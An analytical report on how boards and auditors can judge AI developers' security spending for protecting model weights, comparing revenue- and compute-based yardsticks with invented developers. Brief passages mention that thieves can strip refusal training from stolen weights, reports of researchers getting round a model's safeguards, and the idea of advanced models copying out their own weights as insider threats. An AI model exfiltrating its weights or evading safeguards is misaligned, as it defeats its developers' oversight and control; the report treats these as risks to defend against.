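# How to judge whether an AI developer spends enough on security

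## Say what is protected, what counts as spending and what a yardstick must do

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models store them as large files of numbers, called model weights. Anyone who copies these files gets the model without paying to develop it, and foreign governments have reason to try. Developers therefore pay for security engineers, guards, encryption and closed networks, and their boards, regulators and auditors have to judge whether they spend enough. The familiar rules of thumb for security spending come from ordinary businesses, where a break-in mostly hurts the firm and its customers, but the theft of a leading AI model could also hurt a country.

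### Model weights and what a copy gives the thief

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with billions of stored values, layer after layer, and predicts the next fragment of text. The stored values are called weights. Training adjusts them, over months and on thousands of chips, until the predictions are good. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group on defending AI developers against states, describes weights as "massive matrices" (large grids of numbers) that mostly sit in data centres.

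The weights file matters more than any other part of the system because it holds the result of everything that went into the training. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation of that name, drew on interviews with 32 experts and compared rebuilding a model with running a stolen copy. To rebuild a model, a rival needs the chips, the data and the training methods. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

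A stolen copy also runs without the controls a developer has over its own service, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, and Thiergart points out that whoever holds the weights can remove it.

The owner of a stolen model also loses nothing visible, because the original file stays where it was, and no one can call the copy back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The defender's main physical advantage is the size of the files. Leading models run to terabytes, so a copy takes time to move and creates traffic that a monitor can catch. Technical know-how lacks this protection, since a valuable training trick may fit in a few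 lines of code.

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself. In distillation, a rival instead puts many questions to the model through its normal interface, collects the answers and trains a different model to imitate it. The NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

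### When weights become a strategic asset

Most weights are ordinary commercial property. Weights become a strategic AI asset when their theft would harm a country's security as well as the owner's business. In practice, this depends on what the model can do without safeguards and what the thief could already get elsewhere. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them is useful to any military intelligence service. But if an equally good model is free to download, stealing this one adds little. RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file has no value. Weights can therefore stop being strategic as public models catch up, although by then the developer will usually have a newer model that qualifies.

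In June 2026 the US government came close to drawing the line itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order relied partly on a power to control technologies essential to national security, and followed reports that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government withdrew the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards.

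The order concerned access, not theft, but its reasoning applies more strongly to theft, because a thief has no safeguards to get round. It is still a weak general test. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its grounds, and that Anthropic considered the flaws minor and common to other companies' models. A more consistent test may come from an executive order of 2 June 2026, which sets up classified testing of models with advanced cyber capabilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to prepare for this testing. Until boards and auditors receive the results, they will have to ask whether the country's security officials would have good reason to mind if a hostile government ran the model tomorrow without restrictions.

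### Inputs, outcomes and four yardsticks

A yardstick here is a rule for judging, from facts about a developer, whether its security spending is adequate. Some yardsticks are input measures, which count what the developer puts in, such as money or staff. Others are outcome measures, which describe what the defences achieve, such as which attackers they stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December 2026 that security reviewers had placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of defence. That rating is an outcome measure because it describes the companies' defences and uses no budget figures.

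Inputs are easy to find in the accounts, but a developer can spend a lot on tools that nobody configures properly. Outcomes are closer to what a regulator cares about but much harder to observe. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences held, that no capable state tried, or that one succeeded and nobody noticed.

There are four main candidate yardsticks. Share of revenue is a year's security spending divided by that year's sales, compared with the same figure at other firms. Share of IT or compute spending is the same comparison with the technology budget in place of sales (compute is the chips and data-centre time used for AI work). The value of the protected asset gives a spending target based on how much damage a theft would do and how likely it is. Cost to the attacker is an estimate of the least money, time and skill a thief would need for a given chance of success.

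The two shares are purely input measures. Asset value is a hybrid, because its target is based on the stakes but is still compared with money spent. Cost to the attacker is the only outcome measure.

### Two invented developers

Real developers publish too little about their security to serve as worked examples, so the calculations use two invented developers with illustrative figures.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
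|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Annual compute spending | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| Other annual IT spending | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Staff | 5,000 | 400 |
| Yearly cost of one security employee | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Capability of the weights | equal | equal |

Developer A sells its models widely. It is large but smaller than Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Developer B has hardly begun to sell, and investors pay for its chips. A has 200 times B's revenue, four times its compute spending and about twelve times its staff. Either developer's model file would be equally useful to a spy who wants a model of this quality, so if a yardstick gives the two developers different verdicts, the difference must come from something other than what the thief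 would gain.

### What counts as security spending

Three of the four yardsticks require a figure for security spending, and developers have considerable discretion in choosing one. A reasonable principle is to count any cost the developer itself bears to keep intruders and disloyal insiders away from its systems, premises and weights. Some items clearly qualify, but others require a judgment.

Security spending includes the full cost of dedicated security staff, their software and the outside testers they hire. This covers their work to protect customer records and the payroll, even though that work has no direct link to the weights. Separating it out would be false precision, because an attacker who wants the weights may well start from an ordinary office account.

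Security work by ordinary engineers also counts as spending if the developer can show the hours. This includes rebuilding a storage system so that no single person can export the weights, but not routine bug-fixing that would have happened anyway. The hours should come from time records or a sample of completed tasks, since a manager's guess of "about a tenth of everyone's time" can add more to the total than the whole security department does.

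Physical protection (guards, locks and tamper-resistant equipment) and background checks count as security spending, even though the money often sits in the facilities and personnel budgets. In 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, so physical protection has to extend beyond the data centre.

The cloud provider's own security is harder to count. Many developers rent their computers, and part of the rent pays for the provider's fences and security teams. The provider would maintain most of these for its other customers anyway, and the developer seldom knows what they cost. So only security measures that the developer orders and pays for separately, such as a locked enclosure for its machines, should count. This rule makes comparisons unfair, because a developer that owns its data centres must hire the guards itself and will appear to spend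 more than a renter with identical protection. An auditor can correct for that by noting who runs the buildings and comparing owners only with other owners. An outcome measure avoids the problem because it assesses the protection itself, regardless of who pays for it.

Compute lost to encryption or isolation counts as security spending, but it should be listed separately. Chips may do less useful work per hour when the weights are kept encrypted except inside sealed hardware, or confined to machines with few outside connections. A developer that gives up 3% of its capacity this way is spending on security, just as it would be if it hired more guards. It can measure the loss by running the same job with and without the protection, then value the difference at the price it normally pays for compute. The loss needs a separate line because spending norms from other industries are unlikely to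 include anything like it, so only the developer's direct spending can fairly be compared with them.

Slower research is a real cost of security, and possibly the largest. Thiergart judged that the strict compartments of American secret programmes, where people see only what their own task requires, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies, and that government clearance takes too long for them. But nobody can price the delay in a way an outsider could check. Suppose new access rules hold up 2,000 of Developer A's engineers for a week. If each costs as much as a security employee, the wasted pay is about $23 million, but if the week delays everything the company sells, the loss is a week's revenue, about $385 million. Delays also often have more than one cause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) mentions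 that OpenAI said in August it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it would be hard to determine how much of that slowdown to charge to security. Developers should report such delays in days and staff hours and leave them out of the dollar total.

Three kinds of spending do not count as security spending, however worthwhile they are. Misuse filters stop customers from obtaining dangerous help through the developer's own service, but they do not affect a thief who has the weights. Limits on distillation do not affect such a thief either. Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, does not prevent anyone from stealing the weights. One case is borderline. Thiergart argues that developers should treat advanced models as possible insider threats, able to copy themselves out. Controls that keep a model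 from reaching its own weights count as security spending, but research into why it might try does not.

The last exclusion is security that the developer sells or gives to others, for which headline sums can mislead badly. In September 2026 OpenAI pledged $1 billion to cyberdefence. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the money as subsidised access to its security models, with training, technical help and partnerships, for water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and similar bodies. OpenAI aims to have them use it within about six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* observed that the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, so its cost to OpenAI may be well below $1 billion. The pledge may do a lot of good, but it does not protect OpenAI's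 own weights, except perhaps slightly by helping open-source maintainers, since AI developers also run open-source software.

Company plans can blur this boundary without intent to deceive. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* has five pillars, including wider access to cyberdefence, help for users to protect themselves, and stronger security around the most advanced cyber capabilities. An auditor who saw only a single budget for the whole plan would learn almost nothing about spending on protecting the weights.

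Two honest accountants could therefore examine Developer A's security spending in the same year and reach totals that differ several-fold. Suppose it employs 150 security staff, spends $40 million on tools and outside tests, and has 2,000 engineers who each give 5% of their time to security work and lose another 5% to access restrictions. Its cloud provider's own security makes up 1% of the compute bill, and encryption and isolation use up another 3%. The narrow count includes only the security department's budget, while the wide count includes every cost that security imposes.

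| Developer A, $ million a year | Narrow count | Wide count | By the rules above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated security staff | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Tools and outside tests | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Physical protection and vetting | – | 20 | 20 |
| Security work by ordinary engineers | – | 60 | 60 |
| Cloud provider's own security | – | 120 | – |
| Compute lost to encryption and isolation | – | 360 | 360 |
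| Research time lost | – | 60 | in hours only |
| Total | 130 | 750 | 570 |

For the same firm with the same defences, security spending is 0.65% of revenue on the narrow count and 3.75% on the wide count. Under the rules above, direct spending is $210 million and lost compute is $360 million. If Developer A then made a pledge like OpenAI's and booked it as security at face value, the total would rise from $570 million to $1.57 billion, even though the weights would be no safer.

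Governments have the same trouble. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which keeps a database of American federal cyber spending, says its totals will probably differ from official ones in any year because the government has no standard definition of the term. The group left out work against cybercrime to avoid inflating its count, but it counted broadly for agencies' chief information officers because most cyber work falls under them. It also notes that officials who want to show commitment may prefer a wide definition. A developer under public pressure has the same motive to define security spending widely.

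### Five tests for a yardstick

The amount of spending that counts as enough should rise with the risk. It should go up if a developer's next model is far more dangerous in the wrong hands, or if the likely thieves become more skilled. There is much less reason for it to change if the developer merely sells more subscriptions to the same model. The two invented developers provide a quick check of any yardstick. Their weights would be equally useful to a thief, so the yardstick should give a similar amount for both.

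A yardstick must use something people can measure. Two competent people with the same records should reach similar answers, which the accountants above did not do until they had common rules. Estimates are acceptable if the method is explicit and the answer includes the range of error. This test is in tension with the previous one, because invoices are easy to add up but are a poor guide to danger, and no record shows the size of what matters, the harm from a stolen model.

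An outsider must be able to check a developer against the yardstick, though secrecy limits how openly this can be done. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly publish some details of their defences, but argues that when a failure would do harm beyond the company's own finances, others need a shared understanding of how its measures translate into actual security. The outsider will often have to be an auditor or official who sees the records in confidence and publishes only a conclusion.

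The yardstick should be hard to game. A developer that has to spend a set percentage on security can relabel ordinary engineering as security, buy software that no one installs, or move revenue and compute contracts into an affiliate so that the same spending looks like a larger share. Fixed accounting rules prevent some of this. Testing the defences directly prevents more, because relabelling spending does not stop hired attackers from breaking in, although the developer can still try to steer them towards systems it has prepared.

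The warning must also come early enough to act on, because strong defences take years to build. In May 2025 Thiergart's group was working to give American developers the option of the highest level of protection within three years, and she called this a massive infrastructural effort. An annual account covers money already spent on guarding existing models. A board that waits for it will learn that protection was too weak only after the weights have been exposed for months. The board therefore needs a yardstick it can apply to the model it plans to train next.

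## Measure security spending as a share of revenue

A security budget means little on its own, so it is usually compared with revenue. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue and a $60 million security budget spends 0.6% of its revenue on security. If similar retailers average 0.75%, this one spends $15 million less than it would at the average rate.

### Where the norm comes from

The averages come from surveys of companies' security chiefs. RH-ISAC (2026), an association through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats, reported that average security spending was 0.75% of revenue in 2025, up from 0.57% in 2024. Of the 201 security chiefs who responded in December 2025, 193 worked for its members, which are mainly shops, restaurants, hotels, casinos and makers of consumer goods. The other eight were from the 300 non-members it invited.

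The figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. RH-ISAC asked respondents to choose a bracket and then averaged the midpoints. More than half chose the lowest bracket, 0 to 0.5%, so a minority of heavier spenders pulls the average above what the typical company spends. The sample also grew from 172 companies to 201, and a different mix of companies may explain part of the rise. The respondents' other answers are inconsistent with the figure. They put IT at 3.9% of revenue and security at 5.8% of IT, which would make security only 0.23% of revenue. RH-ISAC suggests that some respondents guessed, and it warns readers not to treat the numbers as exact.

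IANS, a research firm that advises security chiefs, covers 587 of them in its *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025). Of these, 21% work in finance and 21% in technology, industries that might seem closer to an AI developer than hotels are. Their companies spent an average of 0.69% of revenue on security in 2025, the same as in 2024 and up from 0.48% in 2022. Even with so many finance and technology firms in the sample, the average is close to the retail figure, though the summary gives no separate share for either industry.

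Other surveys give very different results. Security Magazine surveys corporate security teams, which deal with workplace violence as well as hackers, and its average rose from 2.3% of revenue in its 2023 report to 7.6% in 2024. A change in who answered or what they counted is a more likely explanation than companies tripling their security budgets in a year. Some benchmarks also have very small samples, such as Gartner's *Consult the Board* (2024), which drew on 23 people.

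A developer that compares itself with any of these averages has to count spending the way the respondents did. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses typical wording. It asks for the information security budget or spending, including hardware, software, internal personnel, contractors and outsourcing. Hardly anyone answering that question would include the few hours a week that engineers in other departments spend on security.

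### Why ordinary firms can use it

Most of the cost of a break-in grows with a retailer's sales. A chain with twice the sales has roughly twice as many customers whose card details a thief could copy, handles twice the payments that a fraudster could divert, and loses twice as much for each day its tills are down. At $10 billion a year, a day's sales are about $27 million. The cost of defence probably grows more slowly, since one monitoring team can watch 500 shops nearly as easily as 400, but a fixed share of sales is still a fair first guess at what a retailer should spend on security.

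Retailers and hotels also face much the same attackers. RH-ISAC's respondents named ransomware, phishing (messages that trick staff into handing over passwords) and attacks through suppliers among their main problems. The gangs behind such attacks mostly want money and do not much care which company it comes from. They have hundreds of possible victims and tend to pick the easy ones, so a hotel chain gets some protection from being no weaker than other chains. But a spy who wants one of the world's best AI models has only a handful of targets and is willing to attack a difficult one.

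The numbers are also easy to get, because revenue is in the accounts and the finance director already has the security budget. Lindemoen, RH-ISAC's chief security officer, says benchmarks are most useful for calibrating a programme against its peers and making the case for it inside the company. The surveys can support both of these modest uses.

Spending benchmarks cannot show that the average is enough. In the IANS survey, only 11% of security chiefs called their teams adequately staffed, and 53% called them understaffed. Security chiefs have an interest in reporting understaffing, but even allowing for that, their answers make the average a questionable target for a company that wants to be safe.

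Security budgets also depend on things other than risk. RH-ISAC asked why budgets would change in 2026 and let respondents give up to three reasons. For increases, 37% cited company growth and 34% the usual annual change, while 20% cited increased risk and 7% an incident or breach. For cuts, the most common reason was company-wide cost cutting. The average is also partly circular. IANS advises security chiefs to support their budget requests with figures from their peers, so one year's average helps set the next year's budgets, whether or not anyone has checked it against the threat.

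### What the norm gives the two developers

At 0.75% of revenue, Developer A should spend $150 million a year on security (0.0075 × $20 billion) and Developer B should spend $0.75 million (0.0075 × $0.1 billion). At $600,000 for each security employee, A could hire 250 people, and B could hire one and have $150,000 left for software. If B spent 32% of its security budget on staff, as RH-ISAC's respondents do, it would have $240,000 for salaries, enough to employ one person two days a week.

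A thief needs only one copy and would gain the same from either developer. A foreign intelligence service would therefore try to steal from B, and the $150 million spent on guarding A would not stop it from getting a model of that quality. To match A's security budget, B would have to spend one and a half times its revenue.

B is an extreme case, but small revenues are common among developers. In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), You and Bye of the research group Epoch AI noted that, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company devoted mainly to building models had revenue of less than $1 billion a year when last measured. For a company of that size, the norm for security spending is less than $7.5 million a year.

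The choice of survey changes the amounts for both developers, but A's target is always 200 times B's.

| Survey average applied | Developer A, $ million a year | Developer B, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57% (retail and hospitality, 2024) | 114 | 0.57 |
| 0.69% (all industries, 2025) | 138 | 0.69 |
| 0.75% (retail and hospitality, 2025) | 150 | 0.75 |
| 2.3% (corporate security teams, 2023 report) | 460 | 2.3 |
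| 7.6% (corporate security teams, 2024 report) | 1,520 | 7.6 |

Whether A meets the 0.75% norm depends on which spending is counted. On the narrow count, which covers only the security department, A spends $130 million, $20 million less than the norm. Its direct spending is $210 million, $60 million more than the norm. It isn't clear from the surveys which figure to use. However, RH-ISAC and IANS both break budgets down into staff, software, outsourcing, projects, hardware, training and discretionary money, with no line for guards or for engineers outside the department. The lower figure is therefore probably the fairer comparison, and it puts A below the norm.

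### When revenue moves and the weights stay the same

Suppose A's sales double to $40 billion because more people subscribe to the same model. The norm rises from $150 million to $300 million, although the model file is no more useful to a thief. If sales instead halve to $10 billion because a rival cuts its prices, the norm falls to $75 million, and A could dismiss half its security staff and still meet the norm.

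Swings of this size are realistic for an AI developer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue went from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Mowshowitz's figure for the later quarter was slightly lower). A norm of 0.75% of revenue would have raised the company's expected security spending from $10.5 million a quarter to about $128 million. Anthropic also released more capable models during that year, so a thief had more to gain by the end of it and some increase was surely right. But the norm would have risen twelvefold even if the company had earned the same revenue by selling its old models to more people.

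Ordinary firms seldom face this problem because their budgets change slowly. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) found that security budgets at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue grew by 5% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. Managers can plan for changes of that size, but few could successfully hire and train twelve times as many security engineers in a year.

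Revenue can also fall for reasons unrelated to the threat, or even for reasons that suggest the threat has grown. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. At 0.75% of revenue, that means $4.5 million less for security because customers paid less to use the models.

When Anthropic took its two newest models offline in June (Fortune, 2026), their weights could still be stolen. If A lost all its sales for the same 18 days, its revenue would fall by nearly $1 billion and its norm by about $7 million, just when the government was most worried about its models.

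Good conduct can also lower a developer's norm, because expelling customers who break its usage rules reduces its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. If A expelled customers who brought in 6% of its sales, its norm would fall by $9 million.

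### What revenue is good for

People who favour measuring security spending as a share of revenue usually argue that revenue shows what a firm can afford. Security is an annual cost, and a firm that pays for it out of sales can keep paying. This argument is sound for a mature company, and a regulator who ignores what firms can afford may set a spending requirement that drives small developers out of business.

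However, revenue is a poor guide to what B can afford. B spends $3 billion a year on compute, thirty times its revenue, because investors expect its models to be worth a great deal. Those investors could pay for far more than $0.75 million of security. A developer with large sales may also have other money to draw on. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, more than eight times its revenue for the quarter.

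High revenue can also make a developer look richer than it is. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that the company spent about $17 billion on operating expenses in the first half of 2026, more than its revenue of $16.3 billion. Customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of that revenue, and many of them have made no long-term commitment, while some of the company's computing contracts require payment for years whether or not it uses the capacity. If sales fell, the company would still owe those payments, and the security budget would be easier to cut. A board that relies on the revenue share would not object to the cut, because the spending target would have fallen along with revenue.

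The revenue share is more useful as a floor. If a developer with A's sales spends a smaller share of revenue on security than a hotel chain does, its board should ask why, and there are few good answers. Meeting the floor shows only that a developer spends at least as large a share as companies with less to protect. The floor also needs a minimum in dollars, or it is worthless for B, which could meet it with one security employee. That minimum has to come from an estimate of the threat or of what the defences cost, because the revenue survey can't supply it.

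At very large revenues, even a small share may be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate protection costs $500 million a year. A developer following the 0.75% norm would need revenue of about $67 billion to spend that much. According to You and Bye, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, so the norm would have given it close to the right budget. The same norm would give A less than a third of what it needed and B less than a five-hundredth. The large developer would have an adequate budget because it sells a lot, even if nobody had considered what a thief could do with the model.

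### How it does on the five tests

A security budget set as a share of revenue fails the most important test, that spending should rise with the risk. The target follows sales, so it can double without any change in risk, or fail to rise as the risk grows. It also gives A and B targets 200 times as far apart as they should be.

The ratio is easier to measure than any other yardstick, and anyone with the accounts can calculate it in minutes. But companies count revenue differently. You and Bye explain that when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI books only the part it receives. Suppose half of A's $20 billion came through cloud companies that kept a fifth of that half. Under OpenAI's method, A's revenue would be $18 billion and its norm would fall by $15 million to $135 million, for the same sales.

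An outsider can check the ratio without learning anything that would help a thief. Auditors already examine a listed company's revenue, and a total for security spending doesn't reveal what protections the company has or where they are. A regulator would need the power to request both numbers from a private developer. It is harder to check that the benchmark suits an AI developer, because no survey has a peer group of AI developers and only two developers have large revenues.

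The ratio is easy to manipulate because a developer can change it without changing its defences. On the wide count, A spends five times the norm. Managers can also move costs out of the security budget. One retail security chief told RH-ISAC about saving money by transferring some costs to other parts of the business. The work still gets done, but "it doesn't have to be in our budget." An auditor comparing two years of such a company's figures would wrongly conclude that it had cut security spending.

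The revenue share also gives a developer little warning of how much it will need to spend. Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and $65 billion seven months later, according to You and Bye. A budget set in January at 0.75% of the first figure would have been about $68 million, but by the end of July 0.75% of revenue would have been about $490 million. The problem is worse for a new model, because the developer has to protect the weights from the first day of training, months before they earn anything. Some models earn little even when they are finished. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that the company had not released its Mythos model widely and was using it with partners to find and close security holes. A thief would badly want such a model, but the more narrowly a developer restricts it, the less it adds to the revenue used to set the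 security budget.

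## Measure it as a share of IT spending, compute spending or staff

A developer pays for chips from the first day of training, so a security budget should grow sooner with a new model if it is tied to technology spending rather than revenue. Ordinary companies already divide their annual security budget by their annual IT budget, which covers computers, software, networks and the people who run them. For an AI developer, this ratio depends almost entirely on whether chips count as IT.

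### The benchmark from ordinary companies

IANS runs its survey with Artico Search, a firm that recruits security chiefs. Respondents' security budgets averaged 8.6% of IT spending in 2020, 11.9% in 2024 and 10.9% in 2025. The security budgets themselves grew 4% in 2025, down from 8% growth in 2024.

The 587 security chiefs answered between April and August 2025, and most worked in the United States. IANS went back to people it had vetted the year before and recruited others. It screens out fake respondents, but respondents report their own budgets. Companies also differ in whether they include security in the IT budget. A company that spends $10.9 million on security and $100 million on other IT has a ratio of 9.8% if it includes security in IT and 10.9% if it doesn't.

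The average is a mean, and in the 2026 edition of the survey, mean budget growth was well above the typical company's. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported average growth of 5% among more than 500 security executives. But *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) gave the median as zero, so at least half of the companies did not increase their security teams' budgets. Press accounts of the 2026 edition focus on growth and AI tools, so the 2025 share of 10.9% is still the one to use.

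Budgets also depend on who owns the company. Hinton reports average budget growth of 14% at companies backed by venture capital and 1% at government bodies and non-profits. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reports that IANS named ownership and financial performance as the two organisational factors that matter most for budget growth. Developer B is funded by investors, so venture-backed companies would be its natural peers. Their faster budget growth shows that their owners are willing to spend, but it doesn't mean the companies face a greater threat.

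Other surveys give lower shares, including RH-ISAC's 5.8%. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) puts the share at around 7%, up from about 2% a decade earlier.

### How the share fell while budgets grew

The share falls whenever IT spending grows faster than security spending. In symbols, if security spending grows at rate *s* and IT spending at rate *t*:

new share = old share × (1 + *s*) ÷ (1 + *t*)

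Security's share of IT spending can fall even when the security budget grows. Suppose a company spent $100 million on IT and $11.9 million on security in 2024. If its security budget grows by 4% to $12.4 million and its IT spending grows by 13.5% to about $113.5 million, security's share falls from 11.9% to 10.9%.

IANS attributes the fall to a rebound in IT spending, driven by AI, cloud computing and software purchases that companies had postponed. Many companies had also already bought the basic security systems and were now paying to run them. The 13.5% in the example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the two surveys covered different samples. The 2024 survey had more than 750 respondents, according to Security Magazine's *New research shows 12% of CISOs faced budget declines in 2024* (2024).

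In April 2026 IANS reported on 355 security chiefs at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Security was still losing share of IT spending at these companies because AI and other infrastructure took a disproportionate part of the new IT money. Purchases of AI computing are therefore already distorting the ratio at companies that only use AI.

If IT spending grows and the security budget barely changes, security's share falls, but protection may or may not weaken. Faster machines for existing work give the company little more to protect, while a new store of customer records gives it a good deal more. A board needs the dollar amounts of both budgets, and some idea of what the new machines hold, before it can draw any conclusion from the ratio.

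### Whether compute counts as IT

Developer A spends $12 billion a year on compute and $0.5 billion on other IT. At 10.9% of IT spending, it should spend about $1.36 billion on security if compute counts as IT (0.109 × $12.5 billion) and about $55 million if it does not (0.109 × $0.5 billion). Developer B spends $3 billion on compute and $0.05 billion on other IT, so its figures are about $332 million and $5 million.

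| Security target, $ million a year | A, compute counted | A, compute left out | B, compute counted | B, compute left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% (retail and hospitality) | 725 | 29 | 177 | 2.9 |
| 7% (general IT benchmark) | 875 | 35 | 214 | 3.5 |
| 10.9% (all industries) | 1,363 | 55 | 332 | 5.5 |

The choice of survey changes the target by a factor of less than two, but counting compute multiplies it by 25 for A and 61 for B.

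There are decent arguments for and against counting an AI developer's chips as IT spending. A bank counts its servers and cloud bill as IT, and the developer's chips are also computers, many of them rented from the same cloud companies, so it would be consistent to count them. But the developer uses its chips to make its product, as a carmaker uses an assembly line. A carmaker would not normally put its assembly line in the IT budget, even though computers run it, and would not expect to give its security team a tenth of what the line cost.

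The benchmark can't settle the matter because it comes from companies that have no such factory. In the IANS averages for 2025, security was 0.69% of revenue and 10.9% of IT spending, which implies that IT spending was roughly 6% of revenue. Including compute, IT spending is 62.5% of revenue at A and more than thirty times revenue at B. A percentage that suits a company with a modest IT department won't necessarily suit either of them.

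Both results for A look wrong when compared with its current security staff. The $55 million is less than the $90 million it pays its 150 security staff. It is also an ordinary amount for a big company. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports an IANS estimate that companies with more than $10 billion in revenue have security budgets of over $30 million a year. The $1.36 billion is 45 times that $30 million. If A spent 39% of it on staff, as the companies in the 2025 survey did, it would employ nearly 900 security people, six times as many as now. B would need about 216, more than half its workforce.

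Whether A appears to spend enough also depends on whether compute counts as IT spending. The security department's $130 million is 26% of A's IT spending without compute, more than twice the benchmark, and 1% with compute, less than a tenth of the benchmark. A regulator could settle the question by defining compute as IT, but would then need a benchmark based on AI developers' spending, and there is none in the surveys.

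### What real developers spend on compute

Real developers also spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI found enough data to break down the spending of three developers: Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. It separated compute for research and training from compute for answering customers' requests. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those figures.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
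|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All compute as a share of spending | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| 10.9% of all compute | 741 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.69% of revenue | 31 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. The main result still holds, because Anthropic's compute bill would have to be nearly 30% lower than estimated for compute to fall to half of its spending.

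Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except compute, including staff. A security budget of 10.9% of compute spending would have taken a quarter of that, while a budget of 0.69% of revenue would have taken about 1%. Both benchmarks come from the same survey, but the first gives a budget 24 times as large as the second.

Total compute partly shares revenue's weakness as a yardstick, because the compute that serves customers grows with sales. Compute for research and training is closer to what a thief would gain. In Epoch AI's split, it made up 60% of Anthropic's compute bill and 95% of Z.ai's. If A resembled Anthropic and B resembled Z.ai, 10.9% of research compute would be $785 million for A and $311 million for B. The targets for these two developers, whose models are equally capable, would differ by a factor of 2.5, a clear improvement on 4.1 for all IT spending including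 compute and 200 for revenue.

However, a measure that leaves out the compute that serves customers doesn't account for the extra security this compute requires. A developer with many customers runs copies of its weights in more data centres, and each of them needs protection.

### Which security costs grow with the chips

A fixed share of compute makes sense only if the cost of security grows in step with compute, and some of it does. The compute lost to encryption and isolation is a percentage of the total, so at 3% it costs A $360 million a year and B $90 million. Someone also has to check new servers for tampering when they arrive, and twice as many servers need roughly twice as many checks. Spending on guards and locks is less closely tied to compute because it grows with the number of sites, and a developer can double the chips in a building without adding guards or locks.

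Other costs depend on people or on design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment about when the company would strengthen its safeguards, lists what the company expected its third-level security standard, ASL-3, to include. The list includes hardware procurement, physical security, access management, software inventories, the handling of activity logs, and traps for intruders. Engineers design one system to control who may read the weights, and it works much the same way for 10,000 chips as for 100,000. The cost of background checks depends on how many employees have access.

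Monitoring is mostly a fixed cost too. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people after allowing for holidays and sickness. More machines produce more logs, but software sorts them first, so the number of alarms that need a person does not have to double when the number of chips does.

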